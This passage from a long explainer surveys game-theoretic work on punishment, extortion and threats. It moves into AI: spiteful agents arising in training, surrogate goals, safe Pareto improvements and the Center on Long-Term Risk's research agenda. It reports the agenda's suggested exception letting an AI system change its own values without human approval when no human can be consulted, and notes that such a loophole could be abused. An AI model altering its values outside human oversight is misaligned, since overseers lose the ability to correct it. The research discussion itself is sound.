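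Tolerating a range of norms can end the dispute. In Kokotajlo's example, the two AI systems claim 67 and 50 units, which is 17 more than the 100 available. They can settle at 58 and 42 if each accepts a shortfall of up to 9 units, but a limit of 8 each would be too low. However, if an agent is known to accept a shortfall of 9 units, others will deliberately take 9 extra. It could instead tolerate only divisions that follow from a recognisable principle, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to land. This rules out claims based on greed alone, although each side will still tend to believe in whichever principle favours it.

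Limiting the punishment helps even if the disagreement continues. If both farmers shut the gates for a third as long, losing a third as much, each keeps about 2.7 of the 4. A limit also matters when each punishment provokes another. Suppose the first harm is 3. If each side answers with half the harm it suffered, the total damage is at most 6, however long the exchange lasts. If each side returns exactly what it suffered, the exchange never ends. If each returns a fifth more, the tenth reply does over 18 units of harm. An agent that means to return equal harm but overestimates its own injuries by a fifth will also return a fifth too much, without knowing it. The farmers could also stop each penalty from provoking another by agreeing that a punishment in good faith under the other's norm doesn't itself call for punishment.

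### Punishing cooperators

The fuel example doesn't explain how the punishers came to be there. Evolutionary models start instead from a mixed population, in which higher-earning strategies spread and lower-earning ones die out. For many years, most of these models allowed only cooperators to punish, and allowed them to punish only those who failed to cooperate. Rand and Nowak (2011) removed this restriction in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. *Antisocial punishment* is the punishment of people who cooperate.

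In their model, players in small groups can contribute to a common pool, free-ride on it, or stay out and collect a fixed income. Suppose a group has five members, a contribution costs 1, the pool triples in value before the participants share it equally, and a loner who stays out gets 1. If all five contribute, each nets 2. A single free-rider among four contributors nets 2.4 while each contributor nets 1.4, so free-riding spreads. Once everyone free-rides, the pool is empty and loners do better. Among loners, two players who join and contribute net 2 each, so cooperation spreads again. The population keeps cycling through these states and spends a similar amount of time in each.

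The restricted model lets contributors punish free-riders. Each punishment lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.3 and the target's by 1. The lone free-rider now gets 2.4 − 4 = −1.6 while each contributor still gets 1.1, so free-riding no longer spreads. The population cooperates most of the time in this model.

Rand and Nowak let every type punish any type, which gives 24 strategies. If three loners punish two contributors, each contributor gets 2 − 3 = −1, while each loner keeps 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so cooperation doesn't spread among loners. Free-riders can also defend themselves by punishing loners. Punishment protects whichever type is already common, and the population returns to something like the original cycle.

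They calculated the long-run results for 100,000 randomly chosen sets of payoffs:

| Who can punish whom | Average level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody can punish | 34% |
| Only cooperators can punish, and only free-riders | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 34% |

With unrestricted punishment, cooperation stayed below 50% in more than 98% of cases. Strategies that punished cooperators were about as common as those that punished free-riders (40% and 41%). The most successful strategies punished only players who acted differently from themselves. Everyone would have gained if all had given up punishing, but a type that punished would have taken over a population without punishment. In the few cases where cooperation exceeded 65%, punishment was very weak, reducing its target's payoff by 0.11 on average, compared with 7.45 across all cases.

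The result depends on loners avoiding a joint project and then seeking out its members to punish them, which seems odd, as Rand and Nowak admit. Julián García and Arne Traulsen showed in 2012 that selection favours cooperation again if free-riders can punish cooperators but loners can't. Rand and Nowak found some preliminary support for punishment by loners in online experiments, in which people who had chosen to stay out later punished high contributors more. But when they removed the option of staying out from the model, cooperation never won, so that version couldn't explain why people cooperate in such experiments at all.

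Later models differ on how much damage antisocial punishment does. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review of models in which players interact mainly with their neighbours, reports the same pattern as Rand and Nowak, with cooperation about as likely as it would be without any punishment. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) identifies a weakness in antisocial punishment. Punishing cooperators also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so free-riders who leave it to others do better than free-riders who do it themselves. Other free-riders can therefore undermine antisocial punishers even if nobody organises a defence.

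How a group organises punishment also matters. *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations* (Salahshour, 2021) models players who pay into a common fund for punishment. In this model, punishment at the punisher's own expense evolves and promotes cooperation. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) again allows every possible strategy. Coordinated punishment of free-riders can emerge, but antisocial and opportunistic players limit how long it lasts.

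Retaliation causes trouble even when the punishment was deserved. Janssen and Bushman, in *Evolution of cooperation and altruistic punishment when retaliation is possible*, start from laboratory and field evidence that people may retaliate when punished, and that this reduces cooperation. Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, finds that retaliation evolves by itself once the model permits it. If new strategies keep appearing at random, punishment can still increase cooperation but can't keep everyone cooperating.

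These results depend on who can punish whom, and the models are much simpler than any real society. But none of them gives a reason to expect punishment to favour useful norms over useless ones unless the modeller builds that in.

### Extortion by a fixed rule

Punishment can also enforce an unequal split of the gains from cooperation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found a family of simple rules that do this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that a player who looks only at the previous round can force a fixed linear relationship between its own average payoff and the other player's, whatever the other does.

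The disk-space game has such a rule. The extortioner decides each day as follows:

| What happened yesterday | Chance that the extortioner shares today |
|---|---|
| Both shared | 9/13 |
| The extortioner refused and the other shared | 7/13 |
| The other refused | 0 |

Each player gets 1 when both refuse. Under this rule, the extortioner's average gain above 1 is always three times the other player's. If the other player always shares, the extortioner shares on 7 days out of 11 and averages about 3.73, more than the 3 it would get from mutual sharing, while the other player averages about 1.91. The other player can't do better than this. Refusing more often lowers both players' payoffs, and if it always refuses, both get 1.

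The number three here is the *extortion factor*. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that with a factor of one, the rule can reduce to tit-for-tat, which shares at first and then copies the other player's last move. So tit-for-tat, which theorists usually treat as a model of fair reciprocity, belongs to the same family as the extortionate rules.

A player who learns by trial and error, and assumes that the extortioner's rule will never change, will drift towards always sharing. But one who understands the situation faces something like the Ultimatum Game. If it refuses, it loses 0.91 per day and the extortioner loses 2.73. An extortioner that can also learn may then find that a less greedy rule earns more. *Outlearning extortioners* develops this idea, arguing that "unbending" strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation. Whether refusing works depends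 on which side adapts, much as in the race to commit. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which an extortionate computer program earned more than a generous one when play was long and people knew they faced a computer.

Extortioners also do badly against each other, so they need more compliant partners. Each insists on gaining three times as much as the other, and the only payoffs that satisfy both are 1 and 1, which leave neither with any gain. Two players following the rule above eventually refuse on the same day and then refuse forever.

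### Agents that want to punish

The players discussed so far punish because a rule requires it or because it brings them something later. An agent may also value the target's loss directly. Suppose it gives a weight a to each unit the target loses. If punishing makes the target lose h and the agent lose k, the agent will punish whenever ah is greater than k. In the blackmail case from the first section, h is 100 and k is 10, so any weight above 0.1 is enough. The retributive threatener there had a weight of 0.15.

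It matters a great deal whether the weight applies all the time or only after a refusal:

| Threatener | After refusal | After payment | Target's loss if it refuses | Target's loss if it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the target's loss | Relents | Relents | 0 | 40 |
| Retributive, weight 0.15 | Harms | Relents | 100 | 40 |
| Spiteful, weight 0.15 | Harms | Harms | 100 | 140 |

The target pays only the retributive threatener. A spiteful one would harm the target anyway, so paying it would just add 40 to the target's loss. To collect anything, a spiteful agent would have to commit to leaving the target alone if it pays, for example by putting down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its word.

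Spite also makes ordinary settlements harder to reach. In Goldstein's example of a war over resources worth 1, any division that gives each side at least 0.4 is better for both than fighting. If each side counts the other's share against its own satisfaction at half weight, each needs at least 0.467 to prefer peace, and the range of acceptable divisions shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.067. Two sides that are indifferent to each other's shares can still settle if each puts its own chance of victory at 60%, but two sides this spiteful can't settle even if each puts it at 55%. At a weight of one, only an equal division prevents war, and above that weight both sides prefer to fight.

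Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describe the same effect. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less because some of what is destroyed belonged to the other side, and enjoys victory more because the loser ends up with less. They use "spite" broadly, to include vengefulness.

### When vengefulness pays

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions such as anger can benefit an agent by committing it to acts it would otherwise decide against. If others know that an agent is inclined to take revenge, they may avoid provoking it, so it may seldom have to act on that inclination. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modeled this kind of reasoning in an evolutionary setting, where agents act on their preferences but selection depends on their material success. A preference for revenge can then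 spread if it changes how others behave, even though each act of revenge leaves the agent materially worse off.

Suppose a thief can take 40 from a victim. A vengeful victim hits back, losing another 10 and making the thief lose 60. If the thief can see that a victim is vengeful, it stays away, and the vengeful victim loses nothing while a forgiving one loses 40. If the thief can't tell them apart and most victims are forgiving, it robs them all, and a vengeful victim loses 50. If it recognises vengeful victims with probability s, they lose 50(1 − s) on average, so they do better than forgiving victims once s exceeds 20%.

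The argument therefore depends on others being able to observe the preference. Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Eddie Dekel and colleagues showing that, in these models, selection doesn't favour unobservable preferences about other agents' welfare. People's faces and reputations may reveal enough about their tempers for this condition to hold. An AI agent's preferences might be easier to observe if others can inspect the agent, or harder if it has learned to conceal them.

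Another study from the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, casts doubt on the argument. An agent that can commit to a course of action doesn't need a preference for it, and once commitments are possible, preferences about others' welfare are no longer the only stable result. The study also describes a "secret handshake", in which mutants enter a wasteful population by copying its behaviour towards everyone except each other. In the fuel example, they would burn fuel and punish as usual, but not punish anyone they recognised as another mutant. They would do at least as well as the rest and spread. On this view, wasteful patterns shouldn't last if evolution can try every possible preference, but this requires that mutants can recognise each other and that enough kinds of mutant arise.

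### Training agents to be less spiteful

Training could produce a spiteful AI system even if nobody wants one, and Macé and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. The most direct is competition. Suppose two agents each score 10 on a task, and the trainer keeps whichever scores higher. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 3 from its rival wins by 9 to 7. If harming others reliably helps the agent win across many different tasks, the agent may come to value it for its own sake. A trainer who selected agents by their own scores alone, rather than by whether they beat a rival, would discard that habit, because it lowers the agent's score from 10 to 9.

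Training on games like Chicken could favour spite for the reason Frank gives, which is that opponents give way to an agent that seems willing to crash. An agent trained to imitate people may learn to take revenge as they do, even on partners it will never meet again. An agent could also learn to punish for good reasons and then punish in cases where those reasons don't apply.

Grim trigger shows how the last of these might happen. Suppose a group of agents learns to cooperate because each would punish any lapse forever. Once they cooperate reliably, the punishment never occurs during training, so nothing in training corrects its harshness. The punishment would appear only later, when an agent met someone who broke its norm, perhaps because they followed a different one.

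Macé and colleagues propose remedies that follow from these causes. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others, use fewer contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss, remove vengeful behaviour from the examples that agents imitate, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalise it. But a useful agent should sometimes punish, or at least risk a conflict, to discourage bad behaviour. An agent may take the same action to deter or to hurt, so a test for spite has to establish why the agent acted.

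Making an agent less spiteful could also backfire. If the retributive threatener's weight falls from 0.15 to 0.05, its threats stop working. This is good if the agent is a blackmailer, but an agent that shares its developers' values would lose a way to deter others and might get worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not notice the change or may already have made commitments. They are also thinking mainly of misaligned systems, whose goals differ from what their developers intended, and people have less reason to worry if such a system gets a worse deal.

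That focus explains why they want to change preferences rather than particular behaviours. An agent tends to preserve its own preferences, so a reduction in spite might last even if developers had failed to control the agent's other goals. But it is unclear whether developers who can't control those goals could reduce spite. If an agent's final goals grow out of motives it acquires early in training, developers have to predict both the motives and what they will turn into. If the early history doesn't matter, developers have to rely on choosing what training rewards. Macé and colleagues say they are not confident that the approach will work, but think it is worth trying partly because some of the measures would take few resources.

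### Threats between groups with different values

When agents have different values, one can sometimes threaten to harm another at little loss to itself. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that groups with different moral views could often all get most of what they want from the far future by trading. For example, if one group cares mainly about our galaxy and another about the total amount of happiness anywhere, the first can have the Milky Way and the second can have the rest.

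The same differences create opportunities for extortion. In one of their examples, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob complies or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice.

The formula for punishment shows why such threats are dangerous. Alice would usually lose something comparable by carrying out a threat against Bob's property. But if she can do 100 units of harm by Bob's standards while losing only 0.1 herself, a retributive weight of just over 0.001 is enough to make the threat credible. Giving in only occasionally would not protect Bob either. If Alice gains 40 from a payment, her threats are unprofitable only if he pays less than 0.25% of the time, which is almost never.

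Only a few of these threats need to be carried out to do enormous damage. Suppose that 2% of all resources are used to carry out threats and the other 98% go into things that Bob values. If a unit used for harm is 10 times as bad for him as a unit used for good is good, he is left with 78% of the best possible result. If it is 49 times as bad, the harm cancels out all the good, and beyond that the future is worse than an empty one. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and that some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. Other views limit how much good can count but not how much harm can, so a richer future in which threats are carried out could be worse than a poorer one.

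People can lose most of their resources this way even if nobody ever carries out a threat. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that those with the right moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and would then keep losing resources to threats without gaining any by making them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt whether all the groups would agree to a law against such threats or obey it. The groups would have to agree on what counts as a threat, and a group that thinks it is punishing a wrong won't accept that it is making a threat.

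The worst case is a group that punishes people for breaking a norm they can't satisfy. In an online forum post, David Althaus warns of fanatical ideologies whose followers think it good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who may include everyone who doesn't share their beliefs. This preference is retributive in form, since it applies only to people who have broken a norm. But for an unbeliever who can't change their beliefs, it has the same effect as spite, because no payment or concession will prevent the harm.

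Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in much depth, and they do not estimate how often groups would make threats or carry them out. They still conclude that preventing threats is worth a serious effort, even if it requires sacrifices. Little public work exists on the subject, partly because researchers fear that spreading the idea could make threats more likely.

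## Theory: agreements and surrogate goals that make carried-out threats less harmful

Some researchers assume that agents will keep making threats and that some targets will refuse to give in. They look for ways to reduce what the two sides destroy when talks fail, without changing either side's bargaining position. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a historical precedent in its 2026 research agenda on the subject. Two champions fight and both armies accept the result, so one side still loses, but most of its soldiers survive.

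### Giving the threatener something else to threaten

In the blackmail case, the threatener loses 10 by inflicting a harm of 100. It gains nothing from the harm and only needs the target to fear it. Suppose the target is a company that has an AI agent negotiate for it. The company trains the agent to also dislike it when a threatener burns 10 of its own money because the agent refused a demand. The agent dislikes this exactly as much as the company losing 100.

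The threatener can now demand 40 and threaten to burn 10 of its own money. The agent reasons exactly as it would about the ordinary threat. The threatener's position hasn't changed either, since it gains 40 if the agent pays and loses 10 if it has to act. Only the company's loss after a refusal is different:

| Outcome | Threatener | Company | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | +40 | −40 | 0 |
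| Agent refuses, threatener harms the company | −10 | −100 | −110 |
| Agent refuses, threatener burns its own money | −10 | 0 | −10 |

If one agent in ten refuses and the threatener always follows through, ordinary threats destroy 11 per attempt on average and the new kind destroys 1. The company still loses 40 in the other nine cases, so the method does not stop extortion from being profitable.

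An added goal of this kind is called a *surrogate goal*. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post a year later. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She makes herself care even more that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists than about staying alive. Bob then threatens to make the sphere instead. Alice may well give in, because she now finds the sphere horrifying, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

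People can't easily give themselves new preferences like this, although Baumann wonders whether strong reactions to flag burning might work similarly. The developer of an AI agent could build the preference in.

### What a surrogate goal needs

A surrogate goal only works if the threatener believes the agent has it. Otherwise, the threatener will make the ordinary threat, and the agent will respond as it would have without the goal, because it still cares about its principal. But once the agent has the goal, it has a reason to hide it, since nobody will threaten to burn money if they don't know that the agent minds. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. A developer could also give the agent the goal from the start, and threateners might be able to check that the agent has it by running an accurate simulation of the agent.

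The surrogate threat should also cost the threatener about as much to carry out as the ordinary one. If burning 1 were enough to frighten the agent, a threatener would profit even if 97% of targets refused, compared with a limit of 80% when it loses 10. If the agent responded only to burning 20, the threatener would go back to threatening the company. A small discount gives the threatener a reason to switch. For example, the agent could treat burning 9 like an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener 10, and the company would give up very little bargaining power.

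Baumann also warns against a surrogate goal that makes threats less profitable. Threateners might punish an agent for adopting such a goal by targeting what the agent cared about before.

Finally, the agent has to give in equally often to surrogate and ordinary threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this *concession equivalence* and points out that it doesn't require a new preference. A rule is enough if it makes the agent as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary threat that is equally credible and would burden the threatener equally.

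Even with all this in place, Bob might threaten Alice with both death and the sphere to put more pressure on her. Baumann suggests that she should mind larger spheres more, without limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes by making the sphere bigger instead of also threatening to kill her. Bob may also prefer to threaten murder because that frightens Alice's whole family, while a threat to make the sphere frightens only her. The relatives could all adopt Alice's surrogate goal, but people whose original goals only partly overlap with hers might then lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted her alone.

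Once Alice cares about the sphere, she also has a reason to protect it with a second surrogate goal, or to delete the first. Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks Alice could avoid the problem by committing to keep the first surrogate goal, but it is unclear how an AI system would do this without also blocking useful changes.

### When only the threatener knows its costs

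In practice, an agent's designer won't know exactly how much the threatener would lose by carrying out each threat. Baumann describes this problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Under Nash's solution, the blackmail target pays 45, which is half the difference between its own loss of 100 and the threatener's loss of 10. Each unit of reduction in the threatener's loss adds half a unit to the payment.

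A threatener that knows both costs will choose the surrogate threat whenever it is the cheaper one. So the target is protected from harm in just those cases where it has to pay more. In Baumann's example, the two costs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The designer can only choose how much cheaper the surrogate threat is on average. If the threats are fully credible, his formulas give these results:

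| Average saving for the threatener | Threats that move to the surrogate goal | Average rise in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 1.50 |

If 5% of threats end in a harm of 100, moving 92% of them to the surrogate goal saves the target an average of 4.6 per threat, for an extra payment of about 1. If the harm is only 10, it saves 0.46, which is less than the extra payment. Surrogate goals therefore make most sense as protection against the worst harms.

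### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal changes one agent, whereas a safe Pareto improvement is a change that several parties make together and that leaves all of them better off, however they would have bargained without the change. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, each principal sends a representative to play a game. The principals trust their representatives' skill but may have no idea what the representatives will do. The principals can jointly tell them to consider only some of the actions and to value the outcomes differently from the principals themselves.

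Showing that such instructions help requires comparing two games without predicting the result of either, which takes two assumptions. The first is that a player never takes a strictly dominated action, one that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such an action therefore doesn't affect how people play the rest of the game. The second is that players treat games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one can be turned into the other by renaming the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs (multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant). Rescaling doesn't change which gambles a player prefers, so a player who would dare in one game has the same reasons to dare in the other.

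The second assumption is the more doubtful one for people, who often coordinate on familiar names and landmarks. Renaming the actions might remove the cue they would have used to decide who should give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, give a more general framework for inferring safe improvements from assumptions about how pairs of games relate.

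### Chicken with a smaller crash

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken in which the second player has an extra option, to concede everything:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The second player never concedes, because swerving is always better. But conceding produces a total of 8, more than any other outcome, and the players can make use of that if they bind themselves beforehand. They agree to play a *token game*, in which each privately writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and both then reveal what they wrote. The papers mean nothing in themselves, but the players have committed to actions and payments that depend on them:

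| | Writes "dare" | Writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **Writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of its 8. If both write "swerve", the second concedes and receives 4. If both write "dare", they draw lots, crashing with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving. This gives each an average payoff of −2, compared with −9 in the original game.

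Both players can accept the token game even if each is sure of winning. A player who expects 5 from the original game would turn down a coin toss between the two winning outcomes, which is worth only 3. In the token game, that player still gets 5 if the forecast is right and does better than in the original game if it is wrong.

The token game keeps some risk of a crash because making crashes less harmful encourages daring unless the other payoffs change too. In the original game's equilibrium where both players choose at random, each dares one time in six, they crash in one of every 36 games, and each averages 2.67. If only the loss from a crash changed, from 9 to 2, each would dare 40% of the time, they would crash in 16% of games, and each would average only 2.2. In the token game, each still dares one time in six, and both average 3.83.

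### Promises that outsiders can check

To use altered instructions, a principal has to show that its representative follows them. This requires inspecting how the representative makes decisions, which is impossible if a leader makes the decision in their head. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies promises that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. A court could enforce such promises, as could the players' fear of losing their reputation.

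The main example is a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each country can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or by making an announcement. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If both send their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. Each country could also claim the entire seaway, including the other's waters, but that is always worse for it than claiming only the disputed part. But if both claimed the entire seaway and only one sent its navy, the payoffs would be 8 and −1, a larger total than 5 and 0.

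The countries can use that larger total in a token game that turns each payoff v into 0.6v + 2. The winner still gets 5, but the loser now gets 2 instead of 0. They produce these payoffs with a lottery that gives the 8 to the winner two times in three and to the loser otherwise. By the same formula, each country loses 4 instead of 10 in a clash. (The 2025 version of the paper gives 5.5, which appears to be a slip.) Nobody has to know what the leaders were thinking, because the moves on paper, the lottery and the countries' actions are all visible.

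Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can credibly reveal what they would have done and then let a joint rule replace the result. This is more powerful, because a safe improvement exists if any outcome the players might reach is wasteful. But it brings back the difficulty of proving what a player would otherwise have done.

### Burning money, paying each other and selling bets

The 2026 paper gives the players three more tools, the least obvious of which is the ability to destroy some of their own gains, or "burn money". In one of its games, a certain outcome gives the first player 4 and the second 0. An improvement has to raise the first player's payoff and keep the second's at 0, because a higher payoff for the second would change how that player compares the outcomes. But nothing the players can do in the game raises the first player's payoff without also raising the second's.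 In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution, the second player promises to destroy its payoff, and the players then choose an outcome that gives each of them 5. The first player ends up with 5 and the second still gets 0. In two-player games where plain token games offer no improvement at all, burning money never creates a gain for both sides.

Payments between the players are more useful than the earlier methods because they can create an improvement even in games with no dominated actions, where those methods allow at most a single agreed outcome. In a game of Chicken where daring successfully is worth 6 to the first player and 5 to the second, payments make the first player better off in three of the four outcomes and leave the second player's payoffs unchanged.

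The third tool is a contract that the players sell to an outsider in advance, sharing the price. In ordinary Chicken with the payoffs above and no option to concede, the players' payoffs total −18 if they crash and 6 otherwise. The players promise that if both write "dare", they will act out a peaceful outcome instead and pay the contract holder the difference of 24. Each player still ends up with −9, so daring is as risky as before, but nobody crashes. A buyer who expects both to dare once in 36 games should pay up to two thirds of a unit for the contract. At that price, the players' average total rises from 5.33 to 6.

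This works like insurance in reverse, since the players collect a sum at the start and pay out if they clash. The buyer must not be able to influence the players, because it profits from a clash. The players also must not learn the price until they have played, since they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is. With these safeguards, an improvement exists in nearly every game whose total payoff isn't fixed.

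### How often improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested the other methods on 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine actions per player, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1:

| Method | Games with a safe improvement | Games where both players can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Altered instructions to representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Agreement on one outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
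| Plain token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but in most of the additional games only one player gains. Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so these percentages are better for comparing the methods than for estimating how often any of them would help in practice.

The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*, and it could bring back the conflict that the improvement was meant to avoid. Using a token game with payments finds an improvement most often, but it also leads to more disagreement. In the random games where both players could gain from this method, they preferred different improvements 63% of the time. With altered instructions, they did so only 3% of the time.

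### Programs that renegotiate

An agent might refuse to take part in a change that would benefit everyone, for fear of looking weak. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when each agent has its own reason to take part. Their agents have definite beliefs about each other, which may be wrong, and act through programs that can read one another.

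In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

A *renegotiation program* starts with the plan the agent would otherwise have used. If the other program also renegotiates, the program computes what the two original plans would lead to. If that result is wasteful and both programs specify the same improvement, such as the third slot, they carry it out. Otherwise, each follows its original plan.

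An agent loses nothing by using such a program if it is sure that others won't punish it for doing so. If the other side doesn't renegotiate or names a different improvement, the agent gets what it would have got anyway. If both sides name the same improvement, it does at least as well. Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda defends the assumption that others won't punish the agent by imagining one that offers a fallback only to those who don't bargain harder against it, so bargaining harder would forfeit the fallback. But the agenda also reports the objection that others may notice only that an agent is willing to renegotiate, and make higher demands of every agent like that.

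DiGiovanni and colleagues also offer a partial solution to the selection problem. Each program announces a set of acceptable fallbacks instead of just one, and the set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under further assumptions about beliefs, each agent is willing to include enough fallbacks to guarantee each side at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes, which is what it would get by conceding fully. In the scheduling example this payoff is 1, so the assistants do no worse than the third slot.

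Each agent can safely offer this much because the offer doesn't reward stubbornness. An assistant that insists on its favourite slot and ends up with the third slot gets 1, which it could have had by giving in. If the third slot were worth 2 to it, it would have a reason to hold out.

In the game of Chicken from the first section, a driver who swerves while the other goes straight loses 1. The guarantee therefore replaces a crash, in which each driver loses 10, with a result in which each loses at most 1. The guarantee helps when conflict is worse than surrender, so it adds nothing for two agents dividing 100 if an efficient deal could leave either with nothing, since failing to agree also leaves them with nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the argument can't establish a stronger guarantee, because in any game where interests partly conflict, agents with unlucky beliefs may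 fail to do better.

According to the agenda, the set-based program needs more work. The program offers its fallback to any program of the same type, however greedy, so a counterpart risks little by being greedy.

### Fighting the war on paper

The fallback can also be a simulated conflict. In the war example from earlier, A puts its chance of victory at 70% and B puts its chance at 60%. If both bind themselves to accept the result of an accurate simulation and divide nothing until it is known, A expects 0.7 instead of the 0.56 it expects from war, and B expects 0.6 instead of 0.48. Their disagreement about who would win rules out a negotiated settlement, but both still prefer the simulation to war.

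The parties have to trust the simulation, and the loser has to hand over the resources while its army is still intact, so parties that can't make binding promises would gain little from this arrangement. A fallback can also be less ambitious. In the agenda's example, two agents make incompatible demands about the values of a powerful successor, and one has threatened to set off a doomsday device. They might agree only that if talks fail, each will try to seize control without using such devices.

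### Cheaper conflict and higher demands

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that people who know about them may change how their agents bargain. After the company in the first example gives its agent a surrogate goal, it loses 40 whenever the agent pays and nothing when the agent refuses, so it would now prefer an agent that never pays. It might train the next version to be tougher, or keep whichever agents lose the least money, without anyone meaning to cheat.

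Threateners can foresee this and go back to threatening the company itself. Suppose its agents by then refuse half of all demands instead of a tenth. Ordinary threats are still profitable at that rate, and each attempt destroys an average of 55, up from 11 before surrogate goals.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and considers two conditions that would prevent the problem. *Participation independence* requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. *Foreknowledge independence* requires it to make the demands it would have made if it had known all along that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a harmless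 fallback. The higher demand makes real conflict more likely when the agent bargains with others that reject the improvement. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary, and the Center calls its definitions of both conditions provisional in its agenda.

One way to keep demands steady is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other decision about bargaining. An agent that minds burnt money as much as real harm has no reason to become more aggressive, so its principal can leave later decisions to it. This is easiest for an AI system that changes its own goals and then bases all its later decisions on them. It is much harder for a company that hires, trains and replaces its agents for years while knowing that their surrogate goals protect it.

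Oesterheld also points out, and the agenda repeats, that showing a surrogate goal is better than the default, no matter how the agent bargains, doesn't show that it is better than every alternative. A target that can commit to a surrogate goal can perhaps also commit to refusing all threats, and the proof doesn't compare the two. The renegotiation approach tries to address this by improving on any program an agent might have chosen, including one that always refuses. The other response is again to adopt the surrogate goal first and consider refusal afterwards, so that any conflict caused by refusing does less harm.

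### Adopting the change too late

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements even if nobody encourages them to. But it worries that a system might commit to a crude threat before considering anything better, or that developers might accidentally rule out the better option. Its research agenda proposes testing current AI models for such mistakes, working out which early decisions would be hard to reverse, and preparing to hand some of the theoretical work to AI assistants. Its researchers have found models mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements, though they call this evidence anecdotal.

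A sensible safety rule could prevent an AI system from ever adopting a surrogate goal. This would happen if a developer forbade the system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system has no way to consult a human, and predicts that this would add minimal risk. The risk depends on how well the developer can define a surrogate goal, since a system with bad motives could use a loose definition to justify other changes to its values.

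## Experiments with people: commitment and punishment

Most of the models so far describe agents that want as much as they can get and expect others to want the same. Economists test such models by having volunteers play the games for real money. If the experimenter assigns people at random to different versions of a game, a consistent difference in behaviour between the groups must come from the rules, because the groups are on average the same.

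### Twelve euros to divide

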